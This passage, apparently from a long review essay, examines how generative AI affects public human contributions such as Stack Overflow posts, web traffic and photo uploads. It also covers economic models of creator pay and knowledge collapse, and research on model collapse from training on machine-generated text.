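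Some of those who stayed now seem to write with a model's help. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) followed 9,573 people across the network who had posted at least three answers in the year before ChatGPT's release and at least three in the year after. Words typical of language models spread more among those on sites with a lot of code. The difference was about 60% of the estimate for the sites as a whole, although only one of the measures was statistically significant. Stack Overflow has banned AI-generated posts since the week after ChatGPT appeared, so these people were either breaking the rule or picking up the models' style. If they were breaking the rule, the post counts overstate how much people still write.

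The ban itself may have reduced contributions to the site. *Unraveling the Impact* found that answers drew more upvotes after the ban, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer newcomers joined in. The ban came within days of ChatGPT's release, so their effects are hard to separate. The study also used Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT and an experiment with 440 participants, which supported the related claim that contributors work harder to display their knowledge when a site restricts AI text.

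### Contributions that moved out of public view

People still have programming problems. *Stack Overflow survey finds developers wary of AI tools* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 65.9% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey use coding assistants or agents, even though only 6.6% would trust AI with an important decision. Their exchanges with these tools may contain much of what they would once have posted in public threads, but they are stored on companies' servers. Responses to the survey, which are also voluntary contributions, have fallen too, from 89,184 in 2023 to more than 49,000 in 2025 and more than 30,000 in 2026.

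*Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests that knowledge may also be moving to workplace chat on Slack, communities on Discord and companies' internal documents. This is likely, but outsiders can't measure how much has moved.

There is better evidence from GitHub, the largest site for sharing and developing code. *Coding Alone?* tracked individual programmers and found that extra output now comes with fewer extra public reviews, comments and mentions of other people's work than it used to. Contacts between projects and with new collaborators also declined, but by less. Comparing people with their own earlier behaviour rules out an influx of quieter members as the explanation, but it can't show that AI was the cause, or whether the missing discussion moved somewhere private or never took place.

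Whether people stop having discussions or move them to private channels may make little difference to a later model, since the discussions are missing from the commons in both cases. The distinction matters for the remedy, though, because a developer can at least bargain for access to private conversations.

### Fewer visits

Evidence of falling traffic is much more common than evidence of falling contributions. The best of it concerns Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which the summaries diverted traffic from the publishers whose work they condensed. PPC Land reports figures from what appears to be the same experiment, which included 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers. When an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results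 fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. Participants didn't rate their experience any better with Overviews than without them.

Random assignment makes these numbers much more reliable than the industry's estimates. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, estimated that top-ranked pages lose 58% of their clicks when Google shows a summary, but that is a correlation, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

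A site's total loss is smaller than either figure. If Overviews appear on half of the relevant searches, and search brings in 60% of a site's visitors, then a 39.8% loss of clicks reduces visits by 0.398 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 12%. The advertising company Teads told investors that page views across its publishers fell by a similar amount, 10–15%, in the third quarter of 2025. At Index Exchange, another advertising company, 69% of publishers had fewer advertising opportunities to sell in 2025. Health and education sites lost the most, and news sites lost much less. Google replies that the remaining clicks are worth more because the people who make them are more interested. That may help a shop, but it does less for a site that is paid each time someone sees an advertisement.

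Losing visitors can lead publishers to shut down sites and stop producing new writing, and there are a few possible examples. Bauer Media Group announced in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three pressures. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. Websites also closed for many reasons before AI, so these cases show how the damage could happen, but not how common it is.

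Wikipedia depends on volunteers rather than advertising. PPC Land reports that its human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because automated crawlers more than made up for the loss. Losing readers doesn't remove any articles, and most readers never edit. Reeves and colleagues compared twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no fall in edits or in the number of editors. This early result predates the reported loss of readers. If new editors start as readers, a smaller audience would reduce editing only after a delay.

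### Photographers who held back their work

Creators may also cut back because they object to how AI companies use their work. In 2020 the photo-sharing site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 of its users' images for AI training and other commercial uses. Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures weren't. Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate and uploaded new work more slowly. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly.

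No good image generator was open to the public in 2020, so these photographers weren't losing sales to AI or using it to make their pictures. They seem to have reacted to the use of their photographs as training data, unlike Stack Overflow users, who stopped posting because they had found something more convenient. Some of the photographs may have gone to other sites or behind a paywall, which would reduce the number shared freely without reducing the number taken.

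### Where people contribute as much or more

AI has also given people new things to talk about. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics chips, rose slightly on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release while most other topics fell, although the rise wasn't statistically significant. Questions tagged with OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total, according to Han and colleagues. This nearly nineteenfold increase in share is so large that the number of these questions must have risen even as the site shrank.

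AI tools can also make individual contributors more productive. According to the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, research by Qiu and Shan found that people who used AI to write answers on help forums posted almost 17% more answers a day. Their answers were also about 23% shorter and easier to read, so they supplied about 10% less text than other users (1.17 × 0.77 ≈ 0.90). Shorter answers can be better, but a model wrote much of the text, and people who relied heavily on AI participated less.

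Deezer's upload figures suggest that music is the clearest case of human supply holding up. People often record songs because they enjoy doing it, whereas few have ever written up a programming error for enjoyment.

That difference in motive is a reason not to assume that the rest of culture will follow Stack Overflow's collapse. The clearest measured declines in contributions are in public programming help and, on a much smaller scale, among the Unsplash photographers. Books, essays and personal websites are harder to judge because counts of new titles and pages include both human and machine work. Even if those counts rise, people may be writing less.

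## Modelling what happens when a system competes with its own suppliers

Post counts show how far contributions have fallen, but not whether they will keep falling or how much the loss will hurt later AI systems. Economists and computer scientists have studied both questions with simplified mathematical models. Some models end in collapse and others in a stable balance. The outcome usually depends on one or two assumptions about how people respond as AI improves.

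### How fast a stock goes stale

The stock of human material can't shrink as long as archives keep it, but the part that is still relevant can. Suppose material loses relevance at a constant rate d and people add a constant flow F each year. The relevant stock settles at F/d, where losses equal additions. If the flow then halves for good, the relevant stock after t years, as a share of its former level, is

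½ + ½ × e^(−dt)

At 10% a year, this gives 68% after ten years, and the figure eventually approaches 50%. The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured d for the web as a whole.

| Relevance lost per year | Relevant stock after 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 68% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% |

News and advice about fast-changing software belong near the bottom row. Grammar, classic novels and most mathematics belong in the top row or lose relevance even more slowly. If the flow of new training data halved, an AI system could therefore become noticeably worse at current software within two years, while its English could hardly change for decades.

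The formula assumes that the flow was steady before it halved, but the web was growing. If the flow had been growing at a rate g, the relevant stock would be just F/(d + g), and halving the flow would shrink it only if d were greater than g. Suppose g was 3% a year, roughly the growth in the number of internet users. At half the old flow, material that ages at 1% a year would keep accumulating, while material that ages at 10% would shrink towards 65% of its former level.

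### When a creator stops

Suppose a creator spends 60 a year on a website, including the value of their time, and earns 100 from it. If a chatbot diverts half the income, the site brings in 50, which is 10 less than it costs. A creator who cares only about money will stop unless someone pays them at least 10. That is a fifth of the diverted income, so keeping a creator going can cost much less than replacing all the income they lost.

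Many people also create for pleasure, for status among their peers or to win an argument. If the owner values running the site as a hobby at more than 10 a year, the site will survive without any payment. AI tools can also cut the creator's costs. If costs fall from 60 to 45, the site makes money again, although a machine may now be writing some of it. A creator who wants to earn more can put the site behind a paywall, in which case production continues but the work leaves the commons.

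The example also assumes that the creator's income doesn't depend on what others do. If many rivals give up, those who remain may get more attention. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) suggests that a loss of human work could make AI output worse and revive demand for human creators. But in some domains of its model, human creation on each topic eventually stops for good, and creators can at best delay this.

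### Why selling training data may still underpay creators

Dai and colleagues argue in *Market Design for AI* that giving creators strong rights over their work, so that AI firms have to buy it, would still leave them earning too little, even if bargaining cost nothing.

In the model, every question a user might ask has a best answer, and each creator's work is an estimate of it. The estimate contains a personal error, which the creator can reduce by working harder. It also contains a shared error, such as a convention or a common prejudice, and creators differ in how much of it they take on. A single AI firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort, the creators decide how hard to work, and the firm combines their work into one answer. The firm's revenue equals the precision of that answer, defined as one divided by the variance of its error.

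If the firm can take the work for free, nobody makes any, because creators in the model have no other income.

The underpayment is easiest to see for a completely original creator, who has none of the shared error. Each unit of this creator's effort adds 1 to the answer's precision. Suppose h units of effort cost the creator h²/2, so that an extra unit costs h. Society does best at h = 1, where an extra unit costs as much as it is worth. But the firm has to offer a price of h per unit to get h units, so it pays h² in total and its profit is h − h². Its profit is highest at a price of ½, where it gets half the ideal effort and makes ¼. At a price of 1, it would make nothing.

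Effort falls less among creators who follow the crowd. Their work overlaps, so the socially ideal effort from each is small. When there are very many such creators, the value of extra effort is inversely proportional to the square of the effort already supplied. The ideal effort h then satisfies h³ = k, for some constant k, and the firm's choice satisfies h³ = k/2. Effort therefore falls to 79% of the ideal (1/∛2), compared with 50% for the original creator.

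Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The name is slightly misleading, because the firm still pays original creators more per unit of effort. The penalty is only that their effort falls further below the ideal. The result excludes creators whose work is almost entirely redundant. The market can pay them for some effort, although ideally they would make none.

In a January 2026 draft of their paper, Dai and colleagues attributed the underpayment partly to the overlap between creators' work. In the July version, they attribute it only to the firm's power as a buyer, and the overlap determines which creators lose most. This makes competition between AI firms more important than the draft implied. Several rival buyers would push prices up, and a creator could sell the same work to all of them. The model has only one buyer, so it probably overstates the underpayment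 wherever developers compete and licences aren't exclusive.

The model also assumes that the firm can measure the quality it is paying for. Dai and colleagues point to software tests and detailed grading rubrics, which work much better for code than for a novel. Because creators in the model have no audience, AI can't take their readers. When creators and AI compete for the same consumers, payments for training data can increase displacement, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026).

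### The "curse of precision"

Dai and colleagues then extend the model over time. Original and derivative work build up in separate stocks, and both age at a constant rate. As the AI gets more precise, the creators of derivative work rely on it more, so their shared error grows and new derivative work is worth less to the firm.

The firm pays all creators the same price because it can't tell original work from derivative work when it buys in bulk. Once extra derivative work is almost worthless, the firm pays every creator but gets value only from the original ones. If one creator in five is original, the firm loses money when the price exceeds about a fifth of what original work is worth. If AI tools make derivative work so easy that only one creator in twenty is original, the limit falls to a twentieth. Original creators can often earn more elsewhere, so they may leave, and their scarcity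 doesn't raise the price enough to bring them back.

If all the original creators leave, buying more derivative work can't replace them. In a simple case, with the model's other constants set to 1, an unlimited amount of derivative work gives a precision of 1 if derivative creators ignore the AI. If the variance of those creators' shared error instead grows by 2 for each unit of the AI's precision, the precision can't exceed 0.5. The single original creator in the earlier example, working at the ideal level, would supply a precision of 1 alone.

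Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision", since the AI's success spoils its later training data. It differs from statistical model collapse because people keep supplying new work.

The argument depends heavily on the firm paying a single price for original and derivative work. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators wouldn't leave if the firm could pay them separately. Developers already do this to some extent, through private datasets from partners and tasks that professionals write for training. The curse is therefore a bigger threat to text that developers buy in bulk. The model also assumes that the firm considers only immediate profit and that the supply of derivative work responds more strongly to price than the supply of original work does. The ceiling on precision applies if all the original creators leave, but the model doesn't prove that they will.

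### A data intermediary

Dai and colleagues propose an organisation that would bargain with the AI firm on behalf of all creators. It resembles ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for American songwriters, but its main job would be to counter the firm's buying power rather than to save everyone the trouble of negotiating.

The intermediary combines the ideal price per unit with fixed payments that divide the gains, because the firm would reject the ideal price alone. In the example of the original creator, the firm would pay 1 for work worth 1 and have nothing left to cover any costs.

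At the ideal level of effort, the creator produces work worth 1 at a cost of ½, for a gain of ½. If the two sides bargain equally well and the intermediary costs nothing to run, each should get half the gain, or ¼. The firm pays 1 and receives a rebate of ¼, while the creator receives 1 and pays a fixed charge of ¼. The firm makes the same profit as it did without the intermediary, and the creator's net income doubles from ⅛ to ¼.

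Dai and colleagues call the fixed payment a "base subsidy", but their formula makes it negative in this case, so the creator pays a charge. They doubt that creators would trust an AI firm that demanded money upfront. An organisation acting for the creators could avoid the problem by deducting the charge from what it pays them.

When there are many creators, the intermediary divides the creators' share of the gains among them according to how much each one's work adds as everyone's effort rises together from zero to the ideal level. Creators who make original work get more because their work adds more.

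This works perfectly only if the intermediary knows every creator's costs, originality and alternative income, and acts faithfully for its members. Dai and colleagues assume all of this and present the design as a benchmark, not a finished policy. They leave open whether membership would have to be compulsory. They also expect prices to become harder to set if AI training becomes the main market for some kinds of work, since there would be no price from another market to copy. In the United States, this kind of collective bargaining would probably need an exemption from antitrust law.

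### When people stop learning

The creators in *Market Design for AI* work for money. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study people who add to public knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug wants to get a system running again. Writing up the solution on Stack Overflow would help many others but bring the engineer little benefit.

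People in this model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as one patient's symptoms. Learning produces both at once. General knowledge goes out of date because the world changes, so each generation has to renew it. AI gives advice about individual cases, which makes people's own learning less worthwhile. They learn less, so general knowledge declines, which reduces the value of learning further.

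Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, X. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + new public knowledge) + Σ²

where Σ² measures how fast the world changes. If people learn nothing new, X falls every period, however good the AI's advice is.

Whether knowledge can collapse completely depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how strongly people cut their effort when the return to effort falls. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return cuts effort by about a third.

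The number 4 comes from what happens when X is close to zero. Change in the world then destroys an amount of knowledge proportional to X² each period, so people have to supply effort proportional to X² to maintain it. The return to effort is proportional to √X, so they supply effort proportional to X^(ε/2). When X is very small and ε is greater than 4, this is less than the effort needed, and knowledge dwindles to nothing. When ε is less than 4, people supply more than enough effort, and knowledge recovers to a stable level.

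When the elasticity is above 4, the model has two stable outcomes, one with a lot of general knowledge and one with none. A community that starts with too little knowledge ends up with none. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs to start with, and beyond a certain accuracy, every community ends up with none, however much it had at the start.

An elasticity below 4 rules out this trap, but general knowledge still falls as AI gets more accurate. Under a technical condition on how much people already know about their own case, welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and then declines towards zero. The decline towards zero depends on the assumption that knowledge of an individual case is worthless without general knowledge.

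The best level of accuracy can be close to the level that causes collapse. In a very large community, the best level is 1/α of the collapse threshold, where α = 1 + 1/ε. Whenever the trap exists, α is below 1.25, so the best level is more than 80% of the threshold. A regulator who exceeded the best level by 25% would therefore cause a collapse.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider adding noise to AI advice to keep people learning. If knowledge had already fallen too far, a regulator would suppress the advice entirely until knowledge recovered, then allow limited accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this politically infeasible, which seems right, since it would mean deliberately making a medical adviser worse. They prefer the other remedy in the model, more effective pooling of what people learn, which always raises welfare in that model.

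However, the way AI does the pooling matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that systems trained on local or topic-specific data can reliably improve learning across a broad class of settings, while a system that updates too quickly can't.

### How much the collapse depends on its assumptions

Nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. This is Kallel and El Louadi's main objection to popular summaries that present collapse as a mathematical certainty. They argue that curiosity, professional norms and institutional duties could keep effort up even when AI gives good advice. A trainee doctor, for example, has to complete years of study even if a chatbot could answer the exam questions.

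They want researchers to estimate the elasticity from field data, but they define it as how much effort falls as AI becomes more accurate. The threshold of 4 applies to a different elasticity, which measures how effort responds to its own return, so the estimate couldn't be compared directly with that threshold.

The threshold also rises if effort has diminishing returns. If public knowledge grows with the square root of people's effort, for instance, the trap requires an elasticity above 8. If machines produce some general knowledge themselves, the worst stable outcome is a low level of knowledge rather than none, although better advice still discourages human learning.

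Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap and are identical, even in what they value. Real communities include older people who know a great deal and may enjoy teaching it. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's stability results. Such teachers could slow a collapse, but they would prevent one only if each generation produced enough people to replace them.

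Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people may spend the time AI saves them on harder problems and share what they learn. If they did this systematically, the central mechanism would fail. Studies of how AI speeds up work don't settle whether people do this, because they measure what a worker gets done, not what others learn from it.

### Why people might come back

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a decline in AI accuracy sends people back to finding things out for themselves. They can discover a fact at a cost c or ask an AI that is right with probability a. If a correct answer is worth 1 and finding out always works, asking the AI is worth a and finding out is worth 1 − c. When a is higher than 1 − c, people ask the AI and supply fewer fresh facts. As the world changes, the AI becomes less accurate, until asking it is no better than finding out.

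The AI's accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, whatever its design or the amount of training data. If c, the cost of original research, is 0.3, the AI is 70% accurate. The model also implies that lowering this cost would make AI more accurate. The outcome is stable, but people end up no better off than they were without AI. Anthropologists know a similar result as Rogers' paradox, in which people who copy others gain nothing on average over those who learn for themselves.

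If the model assumes that some people find learning harder than others do, those people gain from AI, so the paradox no longer strictly holds. Machine-written text still lowers accuracy in this version, from 84% when there is none to 81% when it makes up 30% of all text and 76% when it makes up 60%. These results come from mathematics and simulation, and nobody has tested them with real users or with trained AI systems.

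The main disagreement with Acemoglu and colleagues is about what people do when shared knowledge gets worse. A programmer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may work out the right one and post it, but a programmer who no longer understands the system well enough to start may give up. Giving up is more likely where solving a problem takes years of background knowledge.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) classifies tasks by how strong an incentive people have to do them without AI and by how badly AI deteriorates when trained on its own output. This is a reasonable way to apply the models, because a single answer is unlikely to be right for all of human culture.

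### Human and machine creators in one market

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Creators in their model compete for an audience, and each gets a share of the attention in proportion to the quantity and quality of their work. An AI competes with them, and its output depends on theirs:

AI output = α × (total human output)^β

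where α measures how efficiently the AI uses data and β, between 0 and 1, measures how fast it learns.

With a large audience and many creators, total human output stays between two bounds that don't depend on β. Yao and colleagues describe this as symbiosis because AI changes human output by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large. With the default settings from their simulations, the upper bound is about 2.7 times the lower one when α is 1 and about 9 times when α is 10, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of nearly nine tenths of human output. In the simulations, human output and creators' combined gains both fell as AI improved.

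The hopeful result also depends on the assumption that AI learns only from what people are making now. Under that assumption, if people stopped creating, the AI would produce nothing and the competition would end. A real developer could still train on existing work, so creators don't have this protection where older work stays useful. The assumption is more realistic for news and new software.

In another version of the model, every creator can use AI for free. With a single topic and fairly strong growth in AI output and audience, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to AI. As AI improves, total human output falls, but the remaining human creators produce more on average because they have fewer human rivals. A small group of efficient professionals can therefore do very well while most others stop making their own work.

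With several topics, there may be no stable outcome. Yao and colleagues give an example with two creators. When one switches to AI, the other responds by working less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. This makes AI attractive to the second creator, and the switching continues indefinitely.

Other models of free access to AI are less hopeful. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), no creator strictly prefers to work by hand at equilibrium, whatever the platform pays under the paper's compensation scheme. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators whose effort improves their rivals' work, because the rivals use AI that draws on it. This encourages creators to work less and benefit from others' effort. Two standard ways of dividing attention, giving it all to the best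 work or sharing it in proportion to quality, can leave the market without an equilibrium.

Ohayon and colleagues restore stability by giving each creator a fixed rate of reward for quality, regardless of how well rivals do, so better work by one creator no longer reduces another's reward. This requires the platform to measure quality and identify who benefits from whose work, and even then the best set of rates is hard to compute.

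### Facts that would tell the models apart

A fall in public contributions fits most of these models, so it can't show which is right. Agreement with past data isn't enough either. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), for example, presents a model that links human skill, AI skill, demand for AI answers, and the size and quality of an archive. When calibrated on Wikipedia, the model showed that AI contributions had increased since ChatGPT's release, which the competing models would also predict.

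The models differ more in who leaves, what they do next and whether they return.

| Model | What should happen as AI improves | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, over time | Original creators leave and human work becomes more alike | Firms pay more for original work, and its creators stay |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People learn less and public knowledge declines | People use the time they save to produce more public knowledge |
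| *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* | People resume finding things out when AI becomes unreliable | AI gets worse on new topics, but people don't return |
| Yao and colleagues | High-cost creators switch to AI and the rest produce more | Efficient creators leave first, or those who stay produce less |

New programming libraries are a good test of whether people return to public forums. AI systems can answer few questions about a library when it first appears, so programmers have a reason to ask one another. A surge of public questions that fades once newly trained systems arrive would support *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. The growth in Stack Overflow questions about OpenAI's programming interface partly fits this pattern. But even advanced questions on the site have fallen steeply, so any return has been far too small to make up for the losses.

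Studies disagree about whether most of the users leaving Stack Overflow are newer ones. Neither newness nor reputation is a good measure of the originality or cost of a user's work. A better test would look at creators in the same field, compare those whose work is hard to replace with the rest, and check what AI firms pay each of them.

Researchers could measure the elasticity of effort more directly by giving a random half of a group of programmers a better AI assistant for a year, then recording how much both halves learn, what they publish and what they share only inside their companies. They would need to measure both effort and return, since a change in AI accuracy alone wouldn't give the elasticity in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Private sharing matters because, as Kallel and El Louadi note, people may have moved their reasoning to less visible places rather than stopped.

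## Judging the danger of training on machine output

Even if people keep writing as much as before, the text developers collect now includes machine output. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contained some machine-generated text in August 2026. Later models will learn from part of that text and add more. The fear is model collapse, in which each generation of models is worse or less varied than the one before. Researchers have shown that this happens under some conditions, so the danger depends on how closely developers' practices match those conditions.

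### The bell-curve example

A bell curve is one of the simplest models, with only a mean and a variance (a measure of spread) to learn. Suppose someone draws 100 samples from a real bell curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the samples. They then draw 100 samples from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and so on.

The standard "maximum-likelihood" estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. It comes out slightly too low, because the samples are closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples, the expected variance after t rounds is

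original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples, the expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% a round, and about 61% is left after 50 rounds.

The tails shrink much faster than the variance. In the original curve, 0.27% of values are more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a curve with the same mean and 61% of the variance, about 0.011% of values are that far out, a fall of more than 95%. The share within one of the original standard deviations rises from 68% to 80%, so more of the model's output is what was already common.

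A typical run does worse than the average, which a few lucky runs pull up. By my formula's logic the average run keeps 61% of the variance after 50 rounds, but the median run keeps only about 37%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*

 (2025) argues that the single run is what matters, since a developer trains one sequence of models and can't average over many.

Statisticians can correct the estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100, so that the variance no longer shrinks on average. It still shrinks in a typical run, because the random errors multiply. If a quantity rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, only 99% of it is left. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 for any fixed sample size.

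The speed depends on the sample size. With a million samples a round, the expected variance would take about 500,000 rounds to fall to 61% of its starting value, which is too slow to be a threat. Language is more vulnerable because a rare word or fact has only a few examples, however large the collection is. Suppose each model learns every word's frequency perfectly and writes a new dataset of the same length. A word expected to occur once will be missing by chance from 37% of these datasets, and no later model can then learn it. The table shows the chance of losing a word permanently.

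| Expected occurrences in the dataset | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 20 | Less than 0.001% | 3% |
| 100 | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.001% |

All of this assumes that each round's data replaces the previous round's. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that for bell curves and linear regression, collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in use.

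### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in Nature. They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block. This gave them an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model.

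They measured the damage by perplexity on the original articles. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Without any original data after the first generation, the models' perplexity rose from 20 to 28. This was still far better than OPT-125m's perplexity of 115 before it was trained on any of the articles.

The samples of text look worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also wrote some sequences that the first model would never have produced. Rare human material was disappearing, and new errors were replacing it among the less probable text.

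In a second version, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the decline was small.

The experiment is a poor imitation of the web in other ways too. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the text had lost rare wording before the next model trained on it. Nobody selected or corrected the output, or added anything new.

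### What happens when the old data stays

Developers keep their old web data when they collect new data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, calculated how much this matters in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each fitted model generates new data, with fresh noise, for the next model.

If the new data replaces the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the error after n rounds is n times its first value. If all the data accumulates, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and because the error is squared, it adds only 1/i² as much error. The total is

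1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds | Newest machine data only | Machine data only, but more each round | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column shows that a growing dataset slows the damage but doesn't stop it. To stop it, the training set has to keep the original human data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the analysis to a wider family of statistical models. The bell curve also avoids collapse if the data accumulates. With 100 samples a round, its expected variance settles at about 98.4% of the original, according to a formula in *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024).

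Accumulating machine data alongside human data limits the error, but it doesn't make that data useful. In the regression example, the developer would have done better to ignore the machine data and keep the first model, whose error is 1. With 100 times as much human data, the error would have fallen to about 0.01, roughly 160 times lower than with the accumulated mixture.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The models' prediction error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to them. With image models trained on photographs of faces, error still rose when data accumulated, but much more slowly than under replacement. With accumulation, the faces kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories.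 A test of average error could easily miss this loss of tails.

### Why a small share might matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that as little as 1% machine data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In the simplest version of their analysis, also linear regression, the error is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c²

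where σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of quantities to learn, n is the number of examples, p is the machine share, and c² measures how far the machine data differs from the human data. More examples reduce the first term but not the second, which therefore sets a floor.

With a machine share of 1%, the floor is 0.0001 × c². Even if the machine data is very poor, with c² as large as the noise, the floor is as large as ordinary error only when there are 10,000 examples for each quantity to learn. At a share of 24%, that number falls to about 17. The formula is therefore a good reason to worry about a large share of bad text, but a weak reason to worry about 1%.

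Dohmatob and colleagues reach a different result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues mainly because they assume that machine text is wrong in the same direction every time, rather than containing fresh random noise. Random noise tends to cancel out as data accumulates. With a consistent error, adding more machine text doesn't help, and giving it less weight reduces the resulting error without eliminating it. Real machine text has both kinds of error.

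Their definition of synthetic data is also very broad. It covers any data that differs systematically from the test data. For a model that will answer medical questions, that would include human-written celebrity gossip, the kind of text developers have always trained on.

In language tests with a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even moderate amounts of machine-generated text slowed improvement. They expected improvement to level off eventually, but observed only the slowdown. Larger models were harmed more in some conditions and less in others, so size alone does not reliably protect a model.

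The "human" data in many of these language tests came from machines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, and Mixtral generated those in Dohmatob and colleagues' tests. Such stories use deliberately simple language and contain little of the rare material that people worry about losing.

### When the training set stops growing

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result depends on each model training on everything collected so far. The largest disclosed training set hasn't grown since April 2025, so it may be more realistic to assume that training sets stay the same size. Kazdan and colleagues kept all the data in a growing pool but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. If every round adds as much machine text as there was human text at the start, only a tenth of the sample is human after nine rounds.

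Under a fixed budget, error rose more slowly than under replacement but faster than under full accumulation, and it usually levelled off at a higher value. This held in five settings, from bell curves to small language models. These results suggest that a fixed budget causes gradual damage rather than sudden failure.

They also found that a small amount of machine data can help when human data is scarce, but that any amount hurts when human data is plentiful. Adding a little machine text could therefore improve a model trained on Breton, which has little human text, and harm one trained on English.

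A real developer can give old human text a larger share of the training data instead of sampling at random. That protects old knowledge but doesn't help with subjects that didn't exist when the text was written. If machines write most of the pages about a new programming library from the start, there is no large human archive on it to preserve.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers for *Position* and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in average error, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Another defines it as a change in how much a model gains from more data. The other four concern the model's output, which may lose nearly all variety, merge or drop whole categories, lose rare material, or include things that never occurred in the real data.

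Two teams can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

The next table sorts the main results by three of these meanings.

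| Result | Error grows without limit | Worse than human data alone | Rare material lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, data replaced | Yes, with the corrected estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Regression, data accumulated | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Faces, data accumulated | Unclear, slow rise | Yes | Some |
| Regression, fixed machine share | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Fixed-size samples | Usually no | Yes, in most cases | Not measured |

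Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions of model collapse rest on unrealistic assumptions, especially the deletion of all earlier data, but that the threat to the tails of the distribution is real. This seems right, although several of them also wrote the papers in favour of accumulation, so they are not neutral. They also assume that training sets will keep growing, which the disclosed figures no longer support. They kept the argument in a later version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*.

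### Models that learn from one another

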